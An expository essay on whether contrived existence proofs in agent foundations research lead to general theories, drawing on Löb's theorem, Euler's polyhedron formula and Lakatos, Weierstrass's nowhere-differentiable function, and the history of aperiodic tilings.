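# Toy Existence Proofs in Agent Foundations: Do Odd Constructions Lead to Principled Theories?

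## What a toy existence proof is and what is hoped from it

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are and how ideal or trustworthy ones would reason, decide and change themselves. An agent here is anything that picks actions to bring about some outcome, such as a person, a chess program, or a future AI system far more capable than its makers. Researchers mostly prove theorems about idealised agents. They expect people to build very capable artificial agents, and they want to know beforehand what would keep those agents to the goals their builders intended.

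Standard theories of rational choice describe an agent that stands outside its surroundings, much as a player sits outside a video game. The fullest example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, weights each program of length ℓ bits by 2^(−ℓ) so that simple environments count for more, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so AIXI is not among the environments it models. A real agent, by contrast, is part of the world it acts on, and smaller than that world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) sorts the resulting puzzles into four areas. Decision theory is about what it means to compare actions when the agent could work out in advance which one it will take. Work on embedded world-models is about how an agent can represent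 a world too large to fit inside it. Robust delegation concerns agents that build smarter successors, and it includes corrigibility, which means that an agent does not resist correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Subsystem alignment is about keeping the parts of an agent from working towards goals of their own.

Agent foundations took shape at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute first aimed to hasten smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky abandoned that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of making such systems pursue what people want. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013 and shifted to more engineering-heavy work in 2017, according to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and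 Strategy Update* by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, gave the institute's case for starting with theory. Tests cannot cover every situation that a smarter-than-human system will face, so its builders need to understand both what problem the system is supposed to solve and why this particular system should solve it. The second kind of understanding has to wait until such systems exist, but work on the first could begin at once. Soares and Fallenstein granted that application came before theory in many fields, but argued that certain theoretical insights should come before application where mistakes could kill people.

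In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave to work independently. Nate Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. Few people continue the work. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Abram Demski, Alex Altair, Sam Eisenstat and a handful of others under agent foundations. It separately estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on tiling, an agent's willingness to build successors that share its goals and its way of reasoning, and that three work on Vanessa Kosoy's programme, a mathematical theory of agents built on learning theory. In *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, Iliad invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people in March 2026, the third in its series. Iliad also announced a 2026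 meeting on mathematical alignment research for more than 100 people, with agent foundations as one of several topics.

Almost no agent foundations researchers run experiments. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes days of reading mathematics, pacing and trying to prove theorems. He finds it hard even to think how an experiment would bear on his questions, because the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet. Measurements eventually contradict a chemist's bad theory, but someone working like Altair needs another way to find out whether an idea is any good. One way is to build an example.

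### Constructions and theories

A toy existence proof is an explicit but unrealistic or contrived construction showing that a set of desirable properties can hold together. These properties, or desiderata, are ones that an agent or a method of reasoning ought to have, and before the proof nobody knows whether anything could have them all. The construction may need more computing power than the physical universe could supply, work only in a miniature world with a few known rules, or contain parts that are there only to make the proof work.

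A principled theory is a short general condition from which the desired properties follow, which has more than one instance and rests on no arbitrary choice. An existence proof needs only one example. For example, 8,316 proves that a whole number can be divisible by both 4 and 6, but it doesn't show why it works or which other numbers would. The general condition is being a multiple of 12, which is short, has endless instances, and explains why each one works. A theory must have more than one instance because otherwise a researcher could describe the original construction in grander language and call the description a theory.

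Showing that something is possible can mean three different things. The first is compatibility, which means that the properties do not contradict one another, so something has them all, though perhaps nobody knows how to produce it. The second is an unbounded solution, a procedure that solves the problem given unlimited computing power. The third is a usable procedure, one that finishes on a real machine while the answer still matters. A usable procedure is also an unbounded solution, and an unbounded solution establishes compatibility, but neither implication holds in reverse. AIXI does not fit neatly into these categories, because Hutter specified it completely, yet no finite computation, however large, yields its exact choices.

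### Chess in principle and chess in practice

The favourite illustration in this literature is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and argued correctly that it concealed a human player. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent's choices keep interrupting the sequence. Soares and Fallenstein rightly call the essay remarkably sophisticated in many ways, but Poe had no idea what a solution would look like.

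Claude Shannon gave a toy existence proof in 1950. A chess game is a draw once fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, so every game ends and the tree of possible games is finite. Each final position is a win, a loss or a draw, and earlier positions can be classified by working backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and otherwise it is drawn. Working back to the opening position gives perfect play, and the method represents the opponent's free choices only as branches in the tree.

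It is an unbounded solution and could not work as a practical program, because Shannon put the number of possible games at around 10^120. He then suggested that a real machine might look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions roughly, for instance by counting pieces. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, in 1997. Programmers had needed new ideas to get there, such as alpha-beta pruning, which lets a program skip the rest of a line of play once it has established that the line cannot change its choice of move.

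Shannon's tree was plainly useful, since Deep Blue searched a tree too, and Soares and Fallenstein argue that without trees and backtracking it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical chess rule. But the example is rather weak support for odd constructions, because the tree in exhaustive search comes straight from the rules of the game. Many constructions in agent foundations contain pieces that their inventors chose for convenience, and chess offers no evidence on whether those pieces lead to principled theories.

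### The hope, and how to test it

The strong form of the hope is that toy existence proofs reliably lead to principled theories, as long as the construction has the right properties, however ugly it is. The weak form is that such constructions sometimes help researchers see what a theory has to explain or which desideratum they have missed.

A failed construction can reveal a missing desideratum. Suppose a designer wants an agent that builds a successor only if the successor will serve the same goals. The obvious construction has the agent simulate the successor exactly and check the results. This meets the stated requirement, but the agent must be larger than the successor to simulate it exactly. Each generation would therefore have to be smaller than the last, which is the opposite of what self-improvement is meant to achieve. The designer now knows to add the requirement that the agent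 be able to approve a successor without foreseeing its every action.

A few clear failures would refute the strong form, but a few successes would not establish it, because the successful constructions are the ones people remember. The weak form is too easy to satisfy, since almost any piece of work teaches somebody something. It has content only where one can point to a particular condition or requirement that researchers reached through the construction. Asking the same four questions about every case helps guard against both problems.

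1. Which properties did the construction combine, and had they seemed incompatible? Joining properties that nobody thought to be in conflict is a small achievement.
2. What in the construction was arbitrary? Typical candidates are a constant, an ordering, or a device that another author could just as well have replaced with a different one.
3. Did a short general condition follow, with other instances?
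4. Did that condition come from work on the construction or from elsewhere, and how long did it take?

The question about origin is the easiest to get wrong in hindsight. If a theory comes from another branch of mathematics and happens to cover an old toy construction, we shouldn't credit the construction with leading to it. The time taken also matters. MIRI's leaders gave up on the work in 2024 because they thought results would come too late.

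### Provability, coherence and fixed points

Much of agent foundations uses tools from mathematical logic. A formal system consists of a language, axioms, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones, all precise enough that a computer can check whether a given text is a proof. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a formal system for the whole numbers. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. A sentence is provable in a system if it has a finite proof there.

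A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA does not produce a contradiction. The enlarged system is still unsound, because the new axiom is false.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, prevents a consistent agent that reasons by proof from trusting its own proofs as fully as one might expect. Such trust would mean accepting, for every sentence P, that if P is provable then P is true. By the theorem, a system such as PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it also proves P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", this is □(□P → P) → □P. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is "0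 = 1". A proof of "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to a proof of the system's consistency, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1.

Demski and Garrabrant show how Löb's theorem can lead an agent to take the smaller of two sums. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it knows its own program. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Suppose P is provable. Then the agent, given enough time, finds the proof and takes the five. This makes P true, since the first half is correct and the second half is a conditional with a false "if" part, which counts as true in logic. The system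 can carry out this whole argument, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem it proves P, and the agent takes the five. The reasoning is sound, and P is true because the agent acted on it.

Agents also need degrees of belief, which proofs do not provide. A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability and logic. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add up to 1, a sentence can never be more probable than one it implies, and whatever the axioms imply must have probability 1. The last requirement rules out reasonable uncertainty about calculations not yet done. Somebody who has not calculated the trillionth decimal digit of π may sensibly give "it is a 7" one chance in ten, but coherence allows only 0 or 1 because the axioms determine the digit. No program can compute coherent probabilities for every sentence of arithmetic while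 giving probability 1 to the axioms of PA. Logical uncertainty is the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to sentences before they are proved or disproved, and logical induction is one answer to it.

A fixed-point theorem guarantees that a function sends some point to itself, often without giving a practical way to find that point. Agents run into such points when a prediction affects what it predicts. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p that an epidemic will come, and the public's response changes the real probability to f(p). The forecast is right only if f(p) = p. If f is continuous, such a p must exist, because a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to meet the diagonal. If the government prevents the epidemic whenever the forecast is at least one half, and otherwise lets it come, f jumps and no forecast is right. With a single probability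 and a continuous f, p can be approximated by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. With thousands of probabilities that depend on one another, the theorem still guarantees a consistent set of forecasts, but finding it can take too long to be practical.

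## Hollow polyhedra and functions without derivatives: counterexamples that became theories

Two cases from nineteenth-century mathematics are the best evidence that odd constructions can lead to clean theories. In each, someone described an ugly object that broke a rule most mathematicians believed, and decades later that object was an ordinary case of a general theory. These cases are remembered because they succeeded, so they show only that this can happen, not how often it does.

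### Euler's formula and the solids that broke it

In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in polyhedra, solids with flat faces and straight edges. If V is the number of corners (vertices), E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base, gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof in 1811, and many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought it covered every polyhedron.

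The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, told the story as a dialogue in an imaginary classroom. The pupils defend positions that real mathematicians had taken, and long footnotes give the actual history. Their teacher presents Cauchy's proof as a thought experiment in which the polyhedron is hollow, with a surface of thin rubber. We cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. The flat network has one face fewer, so it remains to show that V − E + F = 1 there. We draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which doesn't change the total. We then remove triangles from the outside, one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

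The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier published exceptions to Euler's formula in 1812–13. He had seen translucent crystals with opaque crystals inside them in a friend's mineral collection, which led him to consider a cube with a smaller cubical cavity. Its surface consists of two cubes that do not touch, so it has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as a single cube, and V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2.

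He also described a solid with a tunnel through it, like a picture frame. Suppose the frame is made of four straight pieces that meet at mitred seams. Each corner has 4 vertices, which makes 16. Each piece has 4 long edges and each seam adds 4 more, which makes 32. Each piece has 4 faces, which makes 16. Vertices minus edges plus faces is then 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Without the seams, the front and back are two ring-shaped faces, the count becomes 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, and the frame satisfies Euler's formula by accident.

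### What mathematicians did with the exceptions

One of the responses to such objects that Lakatos named is monster-barring, which means changing a definition so that the awkward object no longer qualifies. In 1890 Ernest de Jonquières dismissed the hollow cube as two separate polyhedra, because a point cannot travel over its whole surface. To exclude the frame, he required every point to have a plane through it that cuts the solid in a single polygon. Points inside the tunnel have no such plane. Each new clause removes one exception but does not prevent the next. A pupil sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as something for which V − E + F = 2, which Richard Baltzer had in effect proposed in 1860.

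Exception-barring accepts the counterexample as a genuine polyhedron and narrows the theorem to exclude it. In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, a pupil restricts Euler's formula to polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. Two tetrahedra joined along an edge have neither, yet they give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 instead of 2, so the pupil retreats to convex polyhedra, which have no dents. That version is true, but it leaves out many dented solids that also obey the formula, and the pupil could have chosen it without looking at the proof.

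Monster-adjustment means redescribing the object until it fits the formula. Johannes Kepler drew a star-shaped solid, the "urchin", whose twelve faces are five-pointed stars. It has 12 vertices and 30 edges, so the formula gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. Jonquières counted the visible triangles as the faces instead, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2, and concluded that there had never been an exception.

Lakatos preferred lemma-incorporation, in which one finds the step of the proof that fails and makes it a condition of the theorem. For the picture frame, the proof fails at the stretching step. If you inflate the frame, you get a ring rather than a ball, and removing one face doesn't let you flatten a ring. The theorem now covers only "simple" polyhedra, those that do stretch flat once a face is removed. Then another pupil puts a small cube on top of a large one. This solid is simple, but it gives 16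 − 24 + 11 = 3. Here the proof fails at the step that draws diagonals, because the face around the base of the small cube is a ring, and one diagonal across a ring adds an edge without adding a face. So the theorem must also require that any diagonal across a face cuts it in two.

"Simple" is an example of a proof-generated concept, one that mathematicians adopt because they need it for a proof. Nobody studying crystals would have listed stretchability among a crystal's important properties. The concept also covers things that are not polyhedra, such as a globe with a political map on it, as long as no country or sea forms a ring. Lakatos left the idea of a proof-generated concept rather vague. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) points out that every definition ends up in some proof, so he cannot have meant just any concept used in a proof. Another of his examples, Constantin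 Carathéodory's definition of a measurable set, is clearer. A set S is measurable if, for every set A, the measure of A equals the measure of the part inside S plus the measure of the part outside it. It is hard to see why anyone would start from that condition, except that they need it to prove that the measures of separate sets add up.

### Poincaré's explanation of the numbers

Knowing when V − E + F equals 2 does not explain why the other solids give 4, 0 and −6. Lhuilier had a formula for his own exceptions, V − E + F = 2(C − T + 1) + P, where C is the number of cavities, T the number of tunnels and P the number of polygons lying inside faces. It correctly gives 4 for the hollow cube, 0 for the frame and 3 for the cube with a smaller cube on top. The formula is short and general, but it isn't a principled theory, because Lhuilier added a term for each kind of exception he knew. It fails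 for a ring-shaped cavity, and where tunnels branch there may be no definite number of them.

In the 1890s Henri Poincaré turned the problem into algebra. A simplified modern version begins with two tables, one listing the vertices at the ends of each edge and the other listing the edges around each face. The boundary of a set of edges is the set of vertices where an odd number of those edges end. A set of edges with no boundary forms one or more closed circuits. Some circuits, like the one around the top of a cube, are the boundary of a set of faces, and others are not.

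Let r be the number of independent rows in the vertex table, meaning rows that one cannot get by combining the others, and let s be the same number for the face table. Linear algebra then gives three facts:

- V − r is the number of separate pieces of surface.
- E − r is the number of independent circuits. Of these, s bound a set of faces, so E − r − s is the number that bound nothing.
- F − s is the number of independent closed surfaces that the faces make up.

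If we subtract the number of circuits that bound nothing from the number of pieces and add the number of closed surfaces, r and s cancel, leaving V − E + F.

The cube's surface is one piece, every circuit on it bounds something, and it forms one closed surface, so the sum is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. The hollow cube has two pieces and two closed surfaces, so the sum is 2 − 0 + 2 = 4. The frame has two independent circuits that bound nothing, one running along the frame and one around its cross-section, so the sum is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The urchin, with its stars counted as faces, has eight such circuits, so the sum is 1 − 8 + 1 = −6. Jonquières counted triangles instead, which removed the feature that needed explaining.

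The faces still cannot have holes. If you draw one edge across the ring-shaped face of the double cube, the count becomes 16 − 25 + 11 = 2. But you can state the general condition without mentioning cubes, tunnels or convexity, and the same cancellation works in any number of dimensions.

### How much the exceptions contributed

In the dialogue, each exception leads to a better theorem within a few pages. Historically, mathematicians writing in 1827 and 1858 ignored Lhuilier's frame. Lhuilier did not know Cauchy's proof, so he could hardly have asked which of its steps failed for the frame. Cauchy himself imagined a rigid surface, not a rubber one.

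Lakatos acknowledged this. He called the dialogue a "distilled" history, and in a footnote to a later instalment he admitted that one of his characters was historically wrong, joking that real history is often a caricature of its rational reconstruction. Aberdein (2019), in *Mathematical Monsters*, cites David Corfield's complaint that Lakatos is loose with the historical record even in his footnotes. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) accepts that the concepts changed for good reasons, and that the formula picked out a class worth separating, the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere. But it objects that Lakatos presents the method of proofs and refutations as the way such changes happen.

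That objection seems right for polyhedra. In 1851, Bernhard Riemann had introduced the idea of counting how a surface is connected, for his work on functions of complex numbers, and Enrico Betti extended it to higher dimensions in 1871. Poincaré built on both. Polyhedra still gave him a theorem to generalise, since he titled an 1893 note "On the generalisation of a theorem of Euler concerning polyhedra".

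The four questions have mixed answers here. The hollow cube and the frame had flat polygonal faces and a total other than 2, a combination Cauchy's readers thought impossible. Little about them was arbitrary, since any box with a cavity would have worked. A general condition with endless instances did follow, but it took about eighty years and most of its content came from elsewhere.

### A continuous curve with no slope

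Lakatos had a clearer example of his favoured method in Philipp Seidel's 1847 paper on infinite series. Cauchy had claimed that when a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is continuous. Some series break this rule, and Seidel looked for the hidden assumption in Cauchy's proof. He found the condition now called uniform convergence, which requires that, for any permitted error, some fixed number of terms bring the sum within that error at every point at once. The construction of the next monster depends on this concept.

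A function is continuous if its graph has no jumps, and it has a derivative at a point if the graph has a definite slope there. A sharp corner has no slope, but corners seemed to be isolated accidents. In 1806 André-Marie Ampère published what he took to be a proof that continuous functions have derivatives except at isolated points. On 18 July 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a counterexample to the Prussian Academy of Sciences. According to *Differentiability versus continuity* (2018), it shocked the audience. His function is the infinite sum

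W(x) = cos(πx) + a cos(bπx) + a² cos(b²πx) + a³ cos(b³πx) + …

where a lies between 0 and 1, b is an odd whole number greater than 1, and ab > 1 + 3π/2, which is about 5.71. For example, let a = 1/2 and b = 13. Each wave is then half as high as the one before and thirteen times as narrow, so it is 6.5 times as steep.

Continuity is the easy part to prove. The term with a^n never exceeds a^n in size, so the terms after the first N add up to at most a^N/(1 − a) for every x. The convergence is therefore uniform, which makes the sum continuous.

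To see why W has no derivative at any point, fix a point x and a stage m, let k be the whole number nearest to b^m x, and compare the curve's height at x with its height at z = (k + 1)/b^m. For every n from m onwards, b^n z is a whole number, and because b is odd these numbers are either all odd or all even. The waves from stage m onwards are therefore all at their peaks or all at their troughs at z, so their changes in height from x to z do not cancel. The wave at stage m alone changes by at least a^m. Since z is at most 3/(2b^m) away from x, these waves contribute a slope of at least (2/3)(ab)^m. Each earlier wave n has slope at most π(ab)^n, and together the earlier waves contribute less than π(ab)^m/(ab − 1). They cannot cancel the later waves if 2/3 > π/(ab − 1), which is the same as ab > 1 + 3π/2. As m grows, z approaches x and the slope between them grows without limit, so W has no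 derivative at x.

Weierstrass therefore needed the 3π/2 and an odd b only for his method of proof. In 1916 G. H. Hardy showed that ab ≥ 1 is enough for any b greater than 1, whether or not b is a whole number. If ab < 1, the slopes of the waves add up to a finite total and W has a derivative everywhere, so Hardy's condition is exact.

Weierstrass contrived his series so that he could prove it has no derivative anywhere. Riemann had suggested a more natural-looking candidate, the sum of sin(n²x)/n². Weierstrass tried to prove the same of Riemann's series and could not, as *Quadratic reciprocity and Some "non-differentiable" functions* (2017) recounts. In 1970, Joseph Gerver showed that it does have a derivative at some points, where the slope is −1/2.

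### Monsters, and what came after them

In 1893 Charles Hermite wrote to Thomas Stieltjes that he turned aside "with a shudder of horror from this lamentable plague" of functions without derivatives. Poincaré complained in *Science and Method* (1908) that "logic sometimes makes monsters", and that people now invented functions "expressly to put at fault the reasonings of our fathers". He compared the new functions to exhibits in a museum of malformed human and animal foetuses. Aberdein traces the mathematical use of "monster" to this passage. Lakatos reworded the complaint for polyhedra and gave it to his monster-barring pupil. Agent foundations also has a monster, Benja Fallenstein's construction for agents that trust their successors.

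Weierstrass used his function W, which has no derivative anywhere, to show that some power series cannot be extended smoothly beyond the circle in which they converge. The series with terms a^n z^(b^n), for complex numbers z, converges inside the circle of radius 1, and its real part on the circle is W. If the series could be extended smoothly across even a short arc of the circle, W would have a derivative there. *"Algebraic truths" vs "geometric fantasies"* describes how such examples strengthened his view that the theory of complex functions should rest on simple arithmetical operations, whereas Riemann had relied on geometry.

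In 1931 Stefan Banach and Stefan Mazurkiewicz each proved that a typical continuous function has no derivative anywhere. The definition of "typical" takes the distance between two functions on an interval to be the largest vertical gap between their graphs. A collection of functions is thin if, arbitrarily close to any function, there is a whole neighbourhood containing no member of the collection. A property is typical if the functions without it all lie in a countable union of thin collections, which René Baire had proved in 1899 cannot fill a space of this kind. The functions with a derivative at even one point lie in such a union. The key step in the proof is to add a low, steep sawtooth to any function, which hardly moves the graph but makes its slopes as large as you like. This gives a general condition of a sort, though neither the sawtooth nor Baire's theorem depends on Weierstrass's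 series.

A second sense of "typical" came from the physics of Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles in a liquid. A particle typically moves a distance proportional to √h in time h, so its average speed over that time is proportional to 1/√h, which grows without limit as h shrinks. In 1909 the physicist Jean Perrin compared the paths he saw under the microscope to functions without derivatives. Norbert Wiener gave a mathematical model of the motion in 1923, and in 1933 he, Raymond Paley and Antoni Zygmund proved that, with probability 1, a path has no derivative at any time.

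It is harder to say how much of modern analysis came from the monster. Mathematicians were already studying strange functions because of Fourier series, which represent a function as a sum of sines and cosines. *Algebraic vs. analytic* (2026) notes that Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet wrote down a function in 1829 that is 1 at every fraction and 0 everywhere else, and that Weierstrass's own example arose from work on Fourier series. Riemann's theory of integration and Georg Cantor's first steps towards set theory came out of the same subject.

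The best repair of Ampère's theorem also came from work on other problems, namely Fourier series and integration. A function has bounded variation if the total amount by which it rises and falls is finite. Camille Jordan introduced this idea in 1881 to describe when Fourier series converge. In the early 1900s Henri Lebesgue, who was working on integration, proved that every function of bounded variation has a derivative except on a set of measure zero. This is a principled theory of the property Ampère wanted, and it explains what is wrong with W, whose rises and falls add up to infinity on every interval. Mathematicians mostly learned from W to stop trying to prove Ampère's theorem.

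Bernard Bolzano's continuous function with no derivative is also evidence here. He constructed it in the 1830s, but it remained in manuscript until long after his death and had no influence on these developments.

W does better on the four questions than the polyhedra do. It is continuous everywhere but has no derivative anywhere, which a published proof had claimed was impossible. The cosines, the odd b and the 3π/2 were all arbitrary. Hardy found the exact condition 44 years later by working directly on the construction, but it covers only one family of functions. The broader results, on typical functions and bounded variation, owed much more to other work.

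### Broken theorems and wish lists

These counterexamples refuted claims that people expected to be true, whereas a toy existence proof shows that something can have a set of desired properties. Logically the difference is small, because a counterexample to "every continuous function has a derivative somewhere" is also an existence proof for a continuous function with a derivative nowhere, although hardly anyone had wanted such a function.

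The practical difference is larger. When a theorem has a counterexample, its proof has a faulty step, and you can look there for the missing condition. Seidel found uniform convergence that way. Somebody who has built an agent with five desirable properties has no faulty proof to examine, and may not know which features of the agent matter. It helps if there was already an argument that the properties were incompatible. For example, Löb's theorem seems to prevent an agent from trusting a successor that reasons as it does. If a construction achieves that trust anyway, you can check which assumption of the argument it avoids, and that assumption may be a clue to the general condition.

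Hardy's work suggests that varying the arbitrary parts of an ugly construction can also show when the result fails. This requires a family of constructions with adjustable parameters like a and b, which a single contrived agent may not provide.

The argument over definitions applies most directly to agent foundations. One of Lakatos's pupils defends the monster-barrers by saying that Euler's formula was true of the solids its inventors had in mind. The critics had applied a loose definition, a solid with polygonal faces, to objects that nobody had meant to include. A list of desiderata can also admit unintended cases. For example, an agent that never does anything satisfies the requirement that an agent not resist correction. A researcher can exclude it by adding a clause about usefulness, and then add another clause for the next such agent, or can look for the reason it satisfied the original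 requirement.

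## Tiles that never repeat: from 20,426 shapes to one

Aperiodic tiles are the closest parallel in mathematics to the constructions of agent foundations, because their inventor built the first set of them to have two properties at once. Copies of the tiles cover the plane without gaps or overlaps, and they never do so in a repeating pattern. That first set had 20,426 tiles, and since 2023 mathematicians have known a single shape that does the same. (The "tiling" of agents that build successors shares only the word.)

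### Wang's conjecture

In 1961 the logician Hao Wang wanted a procedure for deciding whether formulas of a certain type can be satisfied, and he translated the problem into one about unit squares with coloured edges. The question is whether a given finite set of these squares, with unlimited copies of each, can cover the whole plane if touching edges must have the same colour and no square may be rotated or flipped. A tiling is periodic if you can slide the entire pattern some distance and have it land exactly on itself. Wang conjectured that every set that tiles the plane can also tile it periodically. According to Gardner's *Extraordinary nonperiodic tiling that enriches the theory of tiles* (1977), experts had believed the same of shapes in general for decades.

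If Wang was right, a computer could settle every case, as Robinson (1971) explains in *Undecidability and Nonperiodicity for Tilings of the Plane*. The computer tries every way of filling larger and larger squares with the tiles. If the set cannot tile the plane, the computer eventually reaches a size it cannot fill. If the set can tile periodically, the computer eventually finds a filled square whose opposite sides match, so copies of it can cover the plane. Only an aperiodic set, one that tiles the plane but never periodically, would keep the computer searching forever. So if no procedure can solve Wang's problem, an aperiodic set must exist. The reverse does not follow, because a different procedure might work for aperiodic sets too.

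### Computations made of tiles

Wang's student Robert Berger proved in his 1964 thesis, published in 1966, that no procedure can solve the problem. He did it by making tiles imitate Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop.

In the version that Robinson later simplified, the colours along the top of a row of tiles record everything about the machine at one moment: the symbols on the tape, the position of the reading head and the machine's internal state. Only one row of tiles fits above, and its top edges record the next moment, until the machine stops and no further row fits. Once you lay down a starting tile for a machine with a blank tape, you can therefore complete the tiling if and only if the machine never stops.

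A tiling doesn't have to include the starting tile. If the set includes blank tiles, those alone can cover the plane, so no computation begins. Berger had to force starting tiles into every tiling, with room for longer and longer runs of the machine. A repeating pattern has finite regions of only finitely many sizes, so he needed a framework that never repeats. *An aperiodic monotile* (Smith, Myers and colleagues, 2023) describes Berger's aperiodic set as "a kind of scaffolding" for computations.

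Much of the set was contrived. Berger's thesis already contained a version with 104 tiles. Jeandel and Rao (2015), in *An aperiodic set of 11 Wang tiles*, found that this version left out three necessary tiles and included four useless ones, so the correct number is 103. At least 20,000 of the published tiles were therefore unnecessary for avoiding repetition. Another author could also have coded the signals differently or used notches instead of colours.

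### Robinson's nested squares

Robinson read Berger's paper and wondered how few tiles were needed. By 1969 he had a set of six, if the tiles may be rotated and flipped. They are squares with bumps and dents along their edges in place of colours, and every tile also has bumps or dents at its corners. Some are crosses, each of which faces one of its corners, and the others are arms, which carry lines from one tile to the next.

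The corner bumps force crosses into every second position of every second row (or column). The other markings then force four neighbouring crosses to become the corners of a 3-by-3 block with a new cross in the middle. Four of these blocks become the corners of a 7-by-7 block, again with a cross in the middle. The pattern continues with blocks of side 15, 31 and so on, through all sizes of the form 2^n − 1.

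Suppose such a tiling repeated when you slid it p places to the right. Pick n so that 2^n is larger than p. Somewhere in the tiling, two crosses in the same row face each other at distance 2^n, with only arms between them. Sliding the tiling p places would put the left-hand cross on an arm, a contradiction. Robinson also showed that if a set of tiles has any periodic tiling, it has one that repeats horizontally, so this rules out every period.

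This argument barely depends on the particular bumps. If a set of tiles forces every tiling to group into larger and larger blocks, in exactly one way at each level, then no tiling can repeat, because a shift that preserved the tiling would also have to preserve blocks much bigger than the shift. This short, general condition emerged from an attempt to simplify Berger's construction within five years of its publication.

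Mathematicians usually describe such hierarchies with substitution rules, which replace each tile with a patch of smaller tiles. Applying a rule repeatedly, and enlarging the result each time, produces patches of any size. In 1989 Shahar Mozes gave a general method for turning substitution tilings into sets of Wang's coloured squares, and Chaim Goodman-Strauss extended it in 1998. These theorems let mathematicians choose the hierarchy first and derive the tiles from it.

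### Penrose's pentagons

Roger Penrose reached his tiles by another route, which he describes in *Pentaplexity*. He started by dividing a regular pentagon into six smaller ones, which leaves five thin triangular gaps. He repeatedly divided the smaller pentagons in the same way and looked for the best way to fill the gaps. After a few rounds, the only shapes were pentagons, diamonds, stars and "paper boats". With suitable edges and three versions of the pentagon, these became six tiles that force the hierarchy. He then cut and rejoined them until two were left, which John Conway named the kite and the dart.

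Matching rules at the corners prevent the kites and darts from forming a repeating pattern. If you cut every dart in half along its axis, two half-darts and one kite make a larger dart, and two half-darts and two kites make a larger kite. The larger tiles obey the same rules, so you can repeat the step to build a hierarchy of tiles that eventually become bigger than any supposed period.

Penrose also proved by counting that the tiling never repeats. Let x be the number of kites per dart in a very large region. A large kite contains two small kites and two half-darts, which count as one dart, and a large dart contains the equivalent of one small kite and one small dart. So x = (1 + 2x)/(1 + x), which simplifies to x² = x + 1. The positive solution is the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2. If the tiling were periodic, x would be a ratio of two whole numbers, but the golden ratio is irrational.

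Accounts differ on how much Penrose owed to Berger. In his column, Gardner describes Penrose as searching for smaller sets than Robinson's, but Penrose remembers finding his own six tiles before he heard about Robinson's six from Simon Kochen. His account is first-hand, and his pentagons look nothing like Robinson's squares. But he says he then thought he could do better than six, so the competition to find smaller sets may have given him a reason to continue.

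### Shadows of a higher-dimensional grid

The other general theory of these patterns explains them without hierarchy. In 1981 the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn showed that Penrose tilings are projections of a regular grid in five dimensions.

The same idea works with a line drawn through a square grid of points, with the golden ratio as its slope. You keep only the points in a strip along the line and project each one perpendicularly onto it. If the strip has the right width, the projected points are separated by gaps of two lengths, in an order that never repeats. A repeat would need a step between two grid points exactly parallel to the line, which is impossible because the line's slope is irrational. For the Penrose tiling, you keep the points of the five-dimensional grid that lie in a slice around a suitably tilted plane and project them onto that plane.

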